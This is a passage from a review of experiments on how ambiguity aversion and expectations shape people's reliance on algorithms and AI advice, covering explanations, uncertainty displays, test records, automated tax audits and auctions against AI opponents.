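It is also unclear what ambiguity aversion should have made the workers do. They never learned the right answers, so they couldn't discover how often either they or the model were right. Unaided people judge about 75% to 80% of similar reviews correctly, which is close to the model's accuracy. Someone averse to ambiguity therefore had no obvious reason to prefer the model's judgment or their own.

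### Identical performance with different labels

Researchers can hold actual accuracy fixed by showing everyone the same answers and changing only the name of the source. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, began with a model of a person who judges an answer after learning whether a human or an algorithm gave it. In simplified form, her bias towards the human is

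w × (difference in expected ability) + (difference in dislike).

Here w is the weight she gives to her expectations rather than the answer in front of her. Suppose she expects humans to score 10 points higher than algorithms and dislikes algorithms by the equivalent of 2 points. If the answer is hard to check and w is 0.5, she favours the human by 7 points (0.5 × 10 + 2). If it is easy to check and w is 0.1, she favours the human by 3 points (0.1 × 10 + 2). Making answers easier to check should therefore reduce a bias that comes from low expectations of algorithms, but not one that comes from dislike.

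This model has no term for ambiguity. Antoniou assumes that people are equally uncertain about human and algorithmic ability, which makes it easier to separate the other two causes. Someone who judged algorithms by the lowest ability she considered possible would also become less biased as answers became easier to check, so the test would wrongly classify her caution as a low expectation.

In the experiment, 349 people in Britain each judged whether five answers to economics questions were correct, and earned £0.50 for each correct judgement. Some learned that the answers came from economists, some that they came from AI chatbots, and a control group learned nothing about the source. There were two sets of questions, one with clear mathematical answers and one that required judgement. Everyone who received the same set saw the same answers, three right and two wrong.

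Antoniou subtracted the number of answers each participant called incorrect from the number they called correct, giving a score from −5 to 5. Scores for economists' answers were 0.26 higher than for chatbots' answers on the judgement questions and 0.12 lower on the mathematical questions. Neither difference was significant, so there was no sign of low expectations or dislike, although in principle the two could cancel out.

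The experiment could easily have missed a modest bias. It had only about a 52% chance of detecting a small to moderate effect, and Antoniou treated differences of up to 1.5 points as negligible, a margin equal to 15 percentage points in the share of answers that people call correct.

The payment rule also meant that ambiguity aversion could have little effect on participants' choices. In the model, rejecting an answer yields zero for certain, but in the experiment, calling an answer incorrect was a bet that paid only if the answer was wrong. Suppose a participant thinks the chance that a chatbot's answer is right is between 40% and 80%. In the worst case, she wins 40% of the time by calling it correct and 20% of the time by calling it incorrect. She therefore calls it correct, as she would if she relied on the midpoint of 60%.

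The largest effect came from whether an answer had a label. On the mathematical questions, answers labelled with either source scored about one point higher than unlabelled ones. People may have been wary of unlabelled answers, but either label may also have made an answer seem more likely to be right.

Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, used identical track records instead of identical answers. They showed 900 people 24 sequences of eight outcomes, each a success or a failure, and asked after each sequence whether they would count on the next outcome being a success. Some participants learned that the sequences came from AI models predicting share prices, others from people making the same predictions, and the rest from dice rolls that had to beat a hidden number.

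For both AI and human forecasters, the share of people who counted on a success rose from just over 20% after mostly failures to about 80% after mostly successes. For dice it rose only from about 40% to 65%. An analysis of every answer found that people reacted slightly more strongly to the record of human forecasters than to that of AI, but a simpler comparison of participants' averages found no significant difference. When the successes came late in the sequence, people tended to expect the dice to fail next, but this tendency was much weaker with AI or human forecasters.

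Participants reacted least to the record of the dice, the only source whose workings they could fully understand. If every hidden number from one to six is equally likely, six successes in eight rolls make another success about 70% likely, and two in eight make it about 30% likely, so participants should have paid close attention to that record. Opacity didn't make them less responsive to evidence here, probably because they saw forecasting as a skill and dice as luck. They may have responded too much to the forecasters, since eight predictions of share prices are little evidence of skill.

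Participants then heard how well they had done and chose whether an AI or a human would supply one more sequence. Herold and colleagues had arranged the correct answers so that some people were likely to hear they had done well and others that they had done badly. About four in five of those who had seen only dice chose the AI, and most of those who had been watching humans also switched to the AI. People who heard they had done well were more likely to stay with the source they had seen, and this effect was about the same size for AI and humans.

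As in Antoniou's experiment, participants earned money for being right, whether or not they counted on a success. Neither answer was a safe option, so the results reflect what people expected of each source much more than their attitude to ambiguity.

### Raising the stakes

Overseers often make decisions that affect other people's lives or freedom. In *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues asked 143 students to imagine running a business that could use either an algorithm or human experts. The algorithm succeeded 70% of the time and the experts 60%, and each student received €4 for a success. Only the type of business varied between scenarios. In the serious ones, it drove passengers, read MRI scans or assessed criminal cases. In the trivial ones, it matched couples, chose recipes or forecast the weather.

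In the serious versions, 49% of students chose the human experts, compared with 29% in the trivial ones. Those who chose the experts gave up 40 cents each on average. The odds of winning were not ambiguous, because students could see the ten cards that would decide the result, seven of them winners for the algorithm and six for the experts. People can therefore reject an algorithm even when they know the odds and the odds favour it.

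Maxmin expected utility, which ranks options by their worst-case expected utility, doesn't predict greater caution when lives are at stake. Multiplying every outcome by the same factor never changes how it ranks two options. Suppose a failure causes the same loss, L, whether the algorithm or the experts are responsible. The algorithm's expected loss is 0.3L and the experts' is 0.4L, so the algorithm is better however large L is. Now suppose a student ignores the cards and believes that the algorithm could fail as much as 50% of the time. Its worst-case expected loss is then 0.5L, which is more than the experts' 0.4L, so a maxmin student would reject it for recipes as readily as for MRI scans.

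The smooth model does allow the size of the stakes to matter. Suppose the student thinks the algorithm is equally likely to have a failure rate of 10% or 50%, and knows that the experts fail 40% of the time. If her ambiguity aversion, a, is 0.1, she uses the algorithm when a failure costs 10 and the experts when it costs 100. Ellsberg's cautious decision maker likewise bets on his best guess for pennies but not for large sums. This explanation works only if the students ignored the odds they were given and thought about real algorithms.

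If they did, they may also have changed their estimates. Filiz and colleagues note that people are used to algorithms that forecast the weather, while self-driving cars were less advanced in 2020, when the experiment took place. Students chose the algorithm more often for tasks that computers already commonly did, though this difference narrowly missed significance. The serious stories also raised moral questions that the trivial ones did not, and only about 24 students read each story. The researchers cite a study by Renier and colleagues in which the seriousness of an algorithm's error did not affect how people reacted.

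In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with access to AI advice almost stopped saying "I don't know", even though the advice was usually wrong. Participants who could earn money for accuracy sought and followed the advice less often than those who could not, and they gave more correct answers.

Higher stakes made people less willing to rely on AI in both studies, which reduced their chance of success in one and improved it in the other. In the second, anyone who checked the advice more carefully would have had good reason to follow it less, whatever their attitude to ambiguity. The disappearance of "I don't know" answers is harder to reconcile with ambiguity aversion. A cautious person should have a reason to withhold an answer when an adviser's reliability is unknown, but people seem to have taken the advice as settling the question. When money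 was at stake, they said "I don't know" slightly more often, though still far less than people without AI.

### Which experiments isolate ambiguity

The cleanest comparison is the lottery version of the shopping experiment, where the range of probabilities had no significant effect.

| What the evidence can show | Experiment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Isolates ambiguity | Erlei and colleagues, lottery | The stakes and the midpoint stay fixed, and people have little reason to expect either end of the range |
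| Confounds ambiguity with expected accuracy or harm | Erlei and colleagues, data leaks | People may assume the top of the range |
| | Dietvorst and colleagues; Logg and colleagues | People differ in how accurate they expect humans and algorithms to be |
| | Antoniou, named and unnamed sources | A name may raise the estimate that an answer is right |
| | Herold and colleagues | The records are identical, but beliefs about skill and luck differ |
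| Bears on ambiguity only indirectly | Dietvorst and Bharti | Average performance stays fixed while its variability changes |
| | Schmidt and Biessmann | Ambiguity attitudes differ between workers, but information about the model's accuracy does not |
| | Antoniou, economists and chatbots | Neither verdict is a safe option |
| | Filiz and colleagues | The odds are known |
| | *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* | Payment changes, but information about the advice does not |

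None of these experiments reproduced the hospital's choice between two programs with the same estimated error rate, one well tested and one not. Researchers would have to ask each overseer for her own estimate of each program's error rate and give her a safe alternative, such as doing the task by hand with a known result. If she gave both programs the same estimate but used only the tested one, a difference in expected accuracy could not be the reason.

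## Experiments that add explanations, probability ranges or track records

If an overseer avoids the hospital's untested program because she can't tell how often it goes wrong, better information about its error rate should make her more willing to use it, even if her best guess stays at 15%. Researchers have given people many kinds of information about AI systems, but much of it isn't about the error rate.

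| What the overseer sees | What she can learn from it | What may stay unknown |
|---|---|---|
| How the system works | Whether its method suits the task | How often it fails |
| Reasons for one answer | Whether that answer holds up, if she can check the reasons | How the system reached the answer, and how often it fails |
| A probability for one answer | How likely the answer is to be right | Whether the system's probabilities match its results |
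| A range of error rates | How much nobody knows | Where in the range the true rate lies |
| A test record | How often the system failed in the past | Whether new cases resemble the old ones |

### Explanations that people can check

The most direct way to reduce opacity is to let people see how a model works. In 2021, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this with models that predicted apartment prices. People who could see the workings of a simple model were better at anticipating its predictions than people who couldn't, but they didn't follow its predictions more closely and were worse at catching its large mistakes. If opacity had made people reluctant to rely on the model, seeing how it worked should have made them rely on it more, unless what they saw also lowered their opinion of it.

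Other experiments test explanations of single answers. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues had 731 people find their way out of mazes with help from a simulated AI. On easy mazes, people accepted wrong answers about as often with an explanation as without one. On harder mazes, an explanation made them accept fewer wrong answers, and it helped more when it was easier to understand. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct one earned them more money. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people check an AI's answer when checking is worth the effort. They suspect that many earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations because checking the explanation took about as much work as doing the task.

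A successful network update is worth 10 to the engineer, and her best guess is that it has a 15% chance of failing. If she could find out for certain whether this update will fail, she would proceed only when it was safe, which is worth 0.85 × 10 = 8.5 on average. Proceeding without a check is worth 2.5, so the check is worth up to 6. An explanation that reduces the effort of checking from 8 to 4 on the same scale would therefore lead her to check, although her estimate of the failure rate hasn't changed.

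The check is worth even more to an engineer who follows maxmin and thinks the failure rate could be anywhere from 5% to 25%. Without the check she halts, which is worth 0, but with it her worst case is 0.75 × 10 = 7.5. As in the earlier example, though, she might place no value on a test that reveals only the failure rate. Someone who dislikes ambiguity may therefore benefit more from a way to check individual answers than from a better estimate of the error rate.

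In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 people ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. They chose the questions so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four.

| What people saw with the AI's answer | Accepted its right answers | Corrected its wrong answers | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
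| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Reasons written by the AI | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Reasons written by experts | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| A probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Reading the AI's reasons helped people accept its right answers and correct its wrong ones. Only the people who read them scored higher than the AI, which scored 60%, and they still missed more than half of its mistakes.

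Cohen and colleagues found no such benefit with visual puzzles. People scored 25% alone and between 53% and 61% with the AI's answer, and adding reasons or probabilities made no significant difference. People who read the AI's reasons corrected 16% of its mistakes, while those who saw probabilities corrected 38%, but with 20 people in each group this gap could be due to chance. A written argument is probably easier to check than a written description of a visual pattern, but the two experiments also used different AI models, which may explain part of the difference in their results.

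### Explanations that persuade

Some explanations change what people do without helping them find mistakes. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with MIT Solve, a programme that funds projects with a social purpose. In it, 228 people, 72 of them experts, screened 48 proposals for improving access to health care. Each person worked under two of three conditions: alone, with a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, or with a recommendation and written reasons. On subjective criteria, people followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often when it came with reasons, but the reasons made no significant difference on objective criteria. Experts and non-experts responded similarly.

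These reasons didn't make GPT-4 less opaque. Lane and colleagues describe them as plausible text rather than an account of how the model reached its recommendation. The reasons also included no information about how often GPT-4 was wrong.

A later version of the work, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), reports that the AI improved people's decisions but that adding reasons brought no further improvement. According to Heather Wright's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026), the 2026 version found that recommendations improved decisions only when given without reasons, because the reasons led people to reject proposals that a panel of experts would have kept. The panel's verdict is only a benchmark, since nobody knows which proposals would have succeeded. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* puts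 overall agreement with the AI at about 75% both with and without reasons, so the reasons may mainly have changed which recommendations people followed.

*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 257 medical students in China gave probabilities for possible diagnoses before and after seeing advice from GPT-4, which was right in 73% of cases. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when the AI was wrong, for an average gain of about 3.3 points (0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9). Another version of the paper, *AI Transparency Paradox*, reports a gain of 4.3 points and a loss of 4.6, for an average gain of about 1.9.

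Khanna and colleagues inferred how accurate the students thought the AI was from how far they moved their probabilities. Students who saw explanations acted as if it were 88% accurate when it was right and 79% accurate when it was wrong. Both figures are above 73%, so their deference came with an inflated estimate of the AI's accuracy and doesn't show that they minded ambiguity less.

A convincing explanation is evidence for an answer only if right answers come with convincing explanations more often than wrong ones do. Let r be the ratio between those two frequencies. By Bayes' rule,

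odds that the AI is right, given the explanation = odds beforehand × r.

An accuracy of 73% means odds of 2.7 to 1, and 88% means odds of 7.3 to 1, which is about 2.7 times as high, so the students acted as if r were about 2.7. Khanna and colleagues found that the AI's explanations were equally persuasive whether it was right or wrong, so r was 1 and the explanations should have left the students at 73%. The students' own medical knowledge could explain why they trusted right advice more than wrong advice.

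People can follow a good argument even when the side it supports was chosen at random. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 50 specialists in estimating the effects of policies analysed data with an AI agent. At each of four decisions, the agent argued for one of two defensible options, selected at random. The specialists chose that option 86% of the time. When they later justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent. Going along may have seemed harmless because both options were defensible. The agent always gave its recommendation and arguments together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

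In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students read chest X-rays with an AI's help, and written explanations made them rely on it too much. Even a correct explanation misled them when the AI's diagnosis was wrong. Zewe (2026) reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that non-experts diagnosing skin cancer deferred to an AI even when it was wrong, while clinicians caught more of its errors. The digital health site DHInsights describes a study in which explanations didn't significantly improve doctors' accuracy but made their confidence a better indicator of whether they were right.

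Explanations can also make people defer less. *When Should Humans Override AI?*, from the McCombs School of Business, describes an experiment in which people overrode an AI 4.5 percentage points more often when its explanations highlighted gender instead of factors relevant to the task. They did so because they suspected bias, but these overrides were no more accurate than the others.

Some people prefer an opaque AI system because it lets them avoid an awkward choice. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants made lending decisions with an AI that predicted who would default. When their bonuses depended on repayment, they sought the predictions but avoided explanations, which might have revealed that the AI penalised women or non-White borrowers. They avoided explanations less when Chan hid the borrowers' demographics.

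### Showing how uncertain a prediction is

Designers can also show how far off a prediction might be. In *When Does Uncertainty Matter?*, McGrath, Mehta and colleagues (2020) asked 190 people to estimate apartment rents with a model's help. Some saw a single predicted rent. Others also saw a curve showing how likely various rents were. The curves had the same average but differed in width or shape. Every type of curve brought people's estimates closer to the model's, even a wide curve or one with two peaks.

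Ambiguity aversion could explain this, because even a wide curve replaces an unknown spread of errors with a known one. The curves may also have made the model look more sophisticated and therefore more accurate. Closer agreement with the model did not indicate better judgement, because the researchers had drawn the curves by hand, with widths unrelated to the quality of the predictions.

Other displays have reduced people's reliance on the model or had little effect. In a 2021 study by Leffrang and Müller, cited by McGrath and colleagues, people were less willing to follow a model's forecasts of hospital beds occupied by COVID-19 patients when the display made its uncertainty more prominent. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), most people adopted a language model's estimates whether or not the researchers highlighted its uncertainty or added a disclaimer, although bad advice was as common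 as good.

Part of the disagreement may come from what people assume before they see the display. Suppose the maxmin engineer at first takes the 15% chance of failure as exact and lets the update run. If she then learns that the rate could be anywhere from 5% to 25%, this added information makes her more cautious, and she halts it.

A colleague who has heard no figure might fear a failure rate of up to 50%. His worst case is −15, so he halts. If he learns that the rate is between 12% and 18%, his worst case rises to +1 and he proceeds. A range makes people who decide by the worst case more cautious if its upper end is higher than the failure rate they had feared, and less cautious if it is lower.

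### Exact probabilities and ranges with the same midpoint

Evans and Krueger (2017), in *Ambiguity and expectation-neglect in dilemmas of interpersonal trust*, varied the ambiguity of a probability while holding its midpoint fixed. In their second experiment, 200 Americans made 24 choices between a safe payment and an option that could leave them better or worse off. For half of them, the result depended on whether a partner would share the gains; for the rest, it depended on a random number. Some saw an exact probability of a good result, such as 60%, while others saw a 20-point range centered on the same number, such as 50% to 70%.

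Showing a range instead of an exact probability had no significant effect on how often people took the uncertain option, but it made them respond less to changes in the probability. A ten-point rise in an exact probability roughly doubled the odds that someone would take the uncertain option, while the same rise in the midpoint of a range increased those odds by only about 46%. The pattern was similar for partners and random numbers.

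People reacted to the range with a-insensitivity but showed no general aversion to it, much like the Rotterdam students in the trust game. The average may have stayed the same because the stated probabilities ran from 31% to 72%, close to an even chance. With an AI system that works 95% of the time, the same insensitivity could make people use it less often.

Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested numerical precision on national security professionals and found that those who read numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions, and more open to gathering information, than those who read verbal ones. If ambiguity aversion were the main influence, the group that read verbal probabilities should have been more cautious. But a word such as "likely" can suggest a higher probability than the number it replaces, so the two groups may have had different estimates. When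 the professionals made the estimates themselves, using numbers increased overconfidence, especially among the weaker forecasters.

### Descriptions of data and test records

In nationally representative surveys in six countries, a strong majority preferred a human decision-maker to an algorithm across ten situations, most of them involving serious risks. Briefly describing the data behind the algorithm reduced the share who preferred the human by 11 percentage points, while briefly describing the human's expertise increased it by 3 points. People who read both descriptions were 8 points less likely to prefer the human than people who read neither. These shifts don't show that people had avoided the algorithm because of ambiguity, since learning that it uses a lot of data may make it seem more accurate, and a description of the data leaves its error rate unknown.

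People don't always act on a stated error rate. In another of Cohen and colleagues' experiments, 27 people solved visual puzzles after learning that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. They scored 37% before they saw its answers and 50% afterwards. If the AI's record held for these puzzles, they would have done far better by accepting every answer. Explanations then made them more confident but no more accurate. Everyone heard the 76% figure, so the experiment can't show what difference it made.

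To isolate ambiguity, researchers could vary the length of a test record and leave the error rate alone. If a system fails in a share p of n tests, the 95% confidence interval is roughly

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

With 15 failures in 100 tests, the interval runs from 8% to 22%. With 6,000 failures in 40,000 tests, it runs from about 14.6% to 15.4%. An engineer who treats the interval as her range and follows maxmin halts the update after 100 tests, because her worst case is 10 − 50 × 0.22 = −1. After 40,000 tests, her worst case is about +2.3, so she proceeds. She would switch to proceeding at about 200 tests. An engineer who follows expected utility with a best guess of 15% proceeds in both cases. None of the experiments described here made this comparison.

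### What to show an overseer

For making correct choices, a test record is most useful when it gives separate error rates for different kinds of case. Suppose the hospital's program gets 10% of ordinary scans wrong, but 60% of scans from one unusual machine that produces a tenth of the total. Its overall error rate is still 15%, and using it for every scan is worth 2.5 per scan. With the separate figures, the hospital could use the program for ordinary scans, where it is worth 5 per scan, and give the rest to a doctor, whose readings are worth 2 each. This would raise the average to 4.7. The hospital should also see how many tests each figure is based on, since a 60% error rate in ten scans is much weaker evidence than the same rate in a thousand.

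Overseers also need a probability for each answer, if tests have shown that the system's probabilities match its results. People may need help using these probabilities. In the visual puzzles, Cohen and colleagues tried a rule that accepted the AI's answer when its probability was well above that of the next most likely option, and otherwise kept the person's answer. The rule scored 69.5%, against 60.5% for the people who had seen the same probabilities. They worked out the rule afterwards from those people's answers, so it needs testing on new ones.

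It may help to have overseers write down their own estimate before they decide. In the first of Evans and Krueger's experiments, some people estimated before each choice how likely their partner was to share. They relied on their estimates much more than people who gave them only at the end. Both groups trusted their partners 55% of the time, so estimating first made choices more consistent with beliefs without increasing trust.

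Explanations are worth adding where an overseer can quickly check them against the scan or the network. Khanna and colleagues suggest showing explanations only when the AI's confidence is above a threshold, but this works only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong. According to Okoone, the MIT Solve researchers suggest showing reasons both for and against the recommendation.

A hospital can compare these displays on cases with known answers by counting how often staff accept right advice and how often they correct wrong advice. It also has to weigh how much each matters. In Khanna and colleagues' experiment, explanations improved accuracy on average because the AI was usually right. But suppose a misdiagnosis did four times as much harm in the cases where the AI was wrong, perhaps because those cases involved rarer and more dangerous diseases. The benefit from cases where the AI was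 right would be 0.73 × 6.3 = 4.6, and the harm from cases where it was wrong would be 4 × 0.27 × 4.9 = 5.3, so the hospital would be better off without the explanations.

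## Experiments on people who are audited by a machine or compete with one

Taxpayers can't reject an automated audit the way an overseer can reject an AI system's output, and bidders can't choose who else takes part in an auction. They can only decide how much to risk against a system whose behaviour they have to guess. In theory, people who dislike ambiguity should play it safe when they face an ambiguous opponent. Economists first looked for this effect with human opponents.

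### Human opponents and uncertain enforcement

In *Granny versus Game Theorist* (Eichberger, Kelsey and Schipper, 2006), 18 students in Bonn played twelve games against two real people who had recorded their moves in advance. One was a professor of game theory, and the other was an 84-year-old grandmother from a village in Saxony. The students read that she had found the experiment hard to understand. In one game, a student could take about 25 points for certain or choose an option that gave about 100 points, but almost none if the opponent made one particular move.

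Most of the students (72%) said the professor was easier to predict than the grandmother. On a scale from 0 to 5, they rated their certainty about his behaviour at 3.3 and about hers at 1.6. They also played more cautiously against the grandmother. Across the three types of game, they chose the cautious option 36%, 28% and 55% of the time against her, compared with 21%, 18% and 33% against him. None of these differences quite reaches the usual standard of significance, which is unsurprising with 18 students.

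Even if the differences are real, they could arise without any dislike of ambiguity, because a student who thought the grandmother more likely to make the one damaging move would also choose the cautious option. Eichberger and colleagues asked which of the opponent's moves the students had considered, but not how likely they thought each one was. They also varied the sure payoff from 25 to 97 points, and more students generally took it when it was higher. Ambiguity aversion could explain this, but so could ordinary risk. A student who is 90% sure that the risky option will pay 100 should prefer it to a sure 86 but not to a sure 97. Another 18 students faced only the grandmother and behaved much like students who faced one another, although only nine of the latter were in a comparable position.

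Enforcers may deliberately hide the odds of punishment from people who are considering breaking a rule. In a California laboratory, participants earned $0.60 for keeping to a speed limit or $1.00, minus any fine, for speeding. In some rounds they knew whether they faced a one-third chance of a $0.90 fine or a two-thirds chance of a $0.45 fine. In other rounds they knew only that these two possibilities were equally likely. Participants sped significantly less when they didn't know which fine applied, even though the expected fine was $0.30 in every case and speeding always earned $0.70 on average.

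Anyone could work out that the overall chance of a fine was one half, so there was no ambiguity in Ellsberg's sense. The result looks more like the dislike of two-step lotteries that Jabarian and Lazarus connected with complexity. Complicated enforcement may therefore deter people even when all the odds are public.

Drivers seldom know their exact chance of being caught speeding. *Ambiguity and legal compliance* describes a survey of 1,147 experienced drivers who watched videos of a speeding car. They generally said they would speed less as the chance of being caught became more ambiguous. Ambiguity deterred them more when that chance seemed low than when it seemed high, as predicted by a-insensitivity, the tendency to treat uncertain chances as closer to fifty-fifty. The opposite pattern appeared in a laboratory game with real payments, in which drivers knew the total amount of policing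 on two roads but not how officers had divided it. They tended to avoid the uncertainty when policing was heavy and to seek it when policing was light.

Partial information about the fine itself can also deter lying. *Deterrence Effects of Enforcement Schemes* reports an experiment in which people lied less when they knew only the minimum fine than when they had full information about the possible fines. They may have judged a lie by its worst case, or they may have guessed that the fines were higher than they were.

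### An audit with hidden rules

Sass suggested that a tax authority could use a selection method too complicated for anyone to work out the odds. Protte and Mir Djawadi (2025), in *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors*, ran an experiment close to this idea. Each of 170 students in Paderborn privately drew a card numbered from 1 to 6 and reported the number. One student per session then won a prize of €15 times the reported number, subject to an audit. The researchers had secretly made 95 of the 100 cards 2s, and all but one student drew a 2. A student who drew a 2 could win €30 by reporting it truthfully or up to €90 by lying.

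The chance that the auditor checked the winner's card was one tenth of the reported number, so 60% for a 6. If the report was false, a second draw decided whether the auditor let it pass. For a student who drew t and reported r, the chance of punishment was

r/10 × (r − t)/r = (r − t)/10.

A punished student received only €7.50 times the true number, or €15 for a 2. These rules determine the average prizes for a student who drew a 2.

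| Reported number | Chance of punishment | Average prize |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | €30 |
| 3 | 10% | €42 |
| 4 | 20% | €51 |
| 5 | 30% | €57 |
| 6 | 40% | €60 |

Reporting a 6 gives the highest average prize. However, reporting a 6 instead of a 5 adds only €3 to the average and makes punishment more likely, so a moderately risk-averse student might report a 4 or 5.

Some students faced a human auditor, who drew numbered balls from urns, and others faced a computer program that simulated the draws. In each group, some students read the full rules. The rest learned only that the human or the machine would decide whether to check the card and, if the card didn't match, whether to reduce the prize. The true probabilities were the same for everyone.

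| | Human, rules disclosed | Machine, rules disclosed | Human, rules hidden | Machine, rules hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of students | 48 | 41 | 43 | 38 |
| Honest | 52.1% | 51.2% | 60.5% | 42.1% |
| Exaggerated, but not to 6 | 35.4% | 39.0% | 18.6% | 10.5% |
| Reported a 6 | 12.5% | 9.7% | 20.9% | 47.4% |

Hiding the machine's rules increased the share of students who cheated as much as possible from 9.7% to 47.4% and almost eliminated partial cheating. The share who cheated at all rose from 49% to 58%, but the four groups did not differ significantly on this measure, so there is no good evidence that hiding the rules affected whether students cheated.

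Protte and Mir Djawadi suggest that people who don't know the chance of detection may treat it as the same for every lie. Suppose a student assumes that any false report has the same chance q of punishment, and that punishment means receiving €15. A report of r is then worth

15r × (1 − q) + 15q.

For any q below 100%, this increases with r, so the best lie is a 6. A 6 is worth 90 − 75q on average, which is more than the honest €30 if q is below 80%. The student should therefore either tell the truth or report a 6, and a student who follows maxmin would face the same choice. The pattern could therefore arise without any particular attitude to ambiguity, simply because students with the full rules knew that small lies were safer and the others didn't.

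The students may also have differed in their estimates of the chance of punishment. Those who read the rules could work out that reporting a 6 carried a 40% chance. Protte and Mir Djawadi didn't ask the others what they thought the chance was. If many of those students guessed 20%, they had a better reason to report a 6, however they felt about ambiguity.

Students cheated more when the auditor with hidden rules was a machine, and beliefs about accuracy don't easily explain why. Most students thought humans made more errors and used more discretion, which should have made them more afraid of the machine. Protte and Mir Djawadi suggest that lying to a person feels wrong, whereas overreporting to a machine may feel more like gambling. They cite an experiment by Cohn and colleagues (2022) in which nobody could be caught, yet people still cheated more when they reported to a machine. When the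 rules were disclosed, however, students cheated about as much with either auditor.

The increase in full cheating under the machine, from 4 of 41 students to 18 of 38, is too large to be explained by chance alone. It is less clear that hidden rules mattered more with a machine than with a human. Among students who cheated, hiding the rules raised the average exaggeration by 1.3 with the machine and by 0.8 with the human. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that this gap could easily be due to chance, since each group contained only about 20 cheaters. Everyone in a session also faced the same conditions, and each auditor had only two sessions with hidden rules, so something peculiar to one session could have affected the results.

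### Bidding against an optimising machine

Ferraz and Houf (2026), in *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation*, had 1,395 people in Britain compete in a live all-pay auction for a prize of 100 points. Each person played 30 rounds against the same opponent. Bids rose in steps of 5, and the player who was behind could end the round by conceding or by doing nothing for ten seconds. The higher bidder won the prize, but both players paid their final bid. A player who gave up therefore lost what they had already bid, whereas a taxpayer can avoid an audit's penalty by being honest. In theory, ambiguity-averse players should quit this kind of war of attrition sooner.

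Both players can have an incentive to keep bidding even at a loss. Someone who has bid 95 against an opponent's 100 loses 95 by conceding, but only 5 by bidding 105 and winning. The opponent then faces the same choice. In 14% of pairs, the average closing price was higher than the prize.

Ferraz and Houf used three types of opponent: another participant, an AI trained to imitate human bidders, and an AI trained on the same data but with more weight on decisions that had turned out well. They gave only true descriptions of the opponents and paired each type with several descriptions, which let them estimate the effect of a description separately from the effect of the opponent's play. Researchers can also compare descriptions by deceiving people. *A Computer-Based Method for the Investigation of Human Behavior* describes a repeated chicken game in which some players believed they faced the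 experimenter and others believed they faced a computer, but all faced the same artificial agent.

The median price was 56.2 points when the opponent was human but participants read only that they faced "an opponent". The table gives the estimated effect of telling participants that they faced, or might face, each type of opponent.

| Type named in the description | Change in median price, as a share of the prize | Statistical evidence |
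|---|---|---|
| A human | +6.7% | 95% interval from 1.0 to 12.3 |
| An AI trained to play optimally | −8.8% | 95% interval from −15.8 to −1.8 |
| An AI trained to imitate humans | +0.3% | No detectable effect (p = 0.93) |
| "An AI", with no further detail | −3.2% | No detectable effect (p = 0.28) |

The descriptions also differed in how much they revealed about who the opponent was.

- **Certainty:** the participant read, for example, that the opponent was an AI trained to play optimally.
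- **Risk:** the participant read that there was an even chance of facing, for example, a human or the optimising AI.
- **Ambiguity:** the participant read only that there was "an opponent", with no types or probabilities.

These categories concern the opponent's type. Even someone who was certain she faced an optimising AI had no probabilities for what it would do next.

The estimates in the table don't isolate the effect of ambiguity. Ferraz and Houf's model assumes that naming a type of opponent has the same effect whether people were told they would certainly face it or had an even chance of facing it. Of the 250 pairs in which the description named the optimising AI, 195 had read that the chance was even. The estimates therefore can't show whether people bid differently under certainty than under risk. Comparing either kind of description with "an opponent" doesn't isolate ambiguity either,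 because naming a type also changes what people expect. Someone who read "an opponent" might have been almost sure it was a person.

The pooled estimates count against a simple explanation based on ambiguity. If people bid less because they didn't know who they faced, naming any type of opponent should have raised the price. Naming a human did, but naming an optimising machine lowered it. Calling the machine "an AI" told people less about it than saying it was "trained to play optimally", and if anything had a smaller effect. People's expectations of an optimising machine seem to have mattered more than how little they knew about it.

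The optimising label seems to have made people bid less aggressively when they were winning, rather than back down sooner when they were losing. Players could raise their own bid while already ahead, and they did so about 0.7 fewer times per round when the description named an optimising machine and about 0.6 more times when it named a human. Neither label significantly changed how often people answered an opponent's bid when they were behind. Ferraz and Houf did not plan this analysis in advance.

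After the last round, 78% of participants guessed that they had faced an AI, including 61% of those who had read that their opponent was certainly human. These guesses may not reflect what they believed while bidding. Participants who read different descriptions also played in separate sessions on different dates, so some of the differences between descriptions could come from the sessions.

Facing either AI lowered the median price by 9.3 points, regardless of the description. Both players finished ahead in only 5.1% of pairs with an AI, compared with 14.9% of pairs with two humans. These effects may not apply to other machines. For example, these AIs never conceded when they were only one step behind, so a person could win a round only by raising again while ahead.

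### Games with language models and other AI players

People may treat a machine differently even when they expect it to behave like a person. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) measured people's expectations separately from their choices in several games, including chicken. Participants expected AI players to be as cooperative as humans but cooperated less with the AI players, though only when cooperating less served their own interests. They felt guilty about exploiting humans but not AI.

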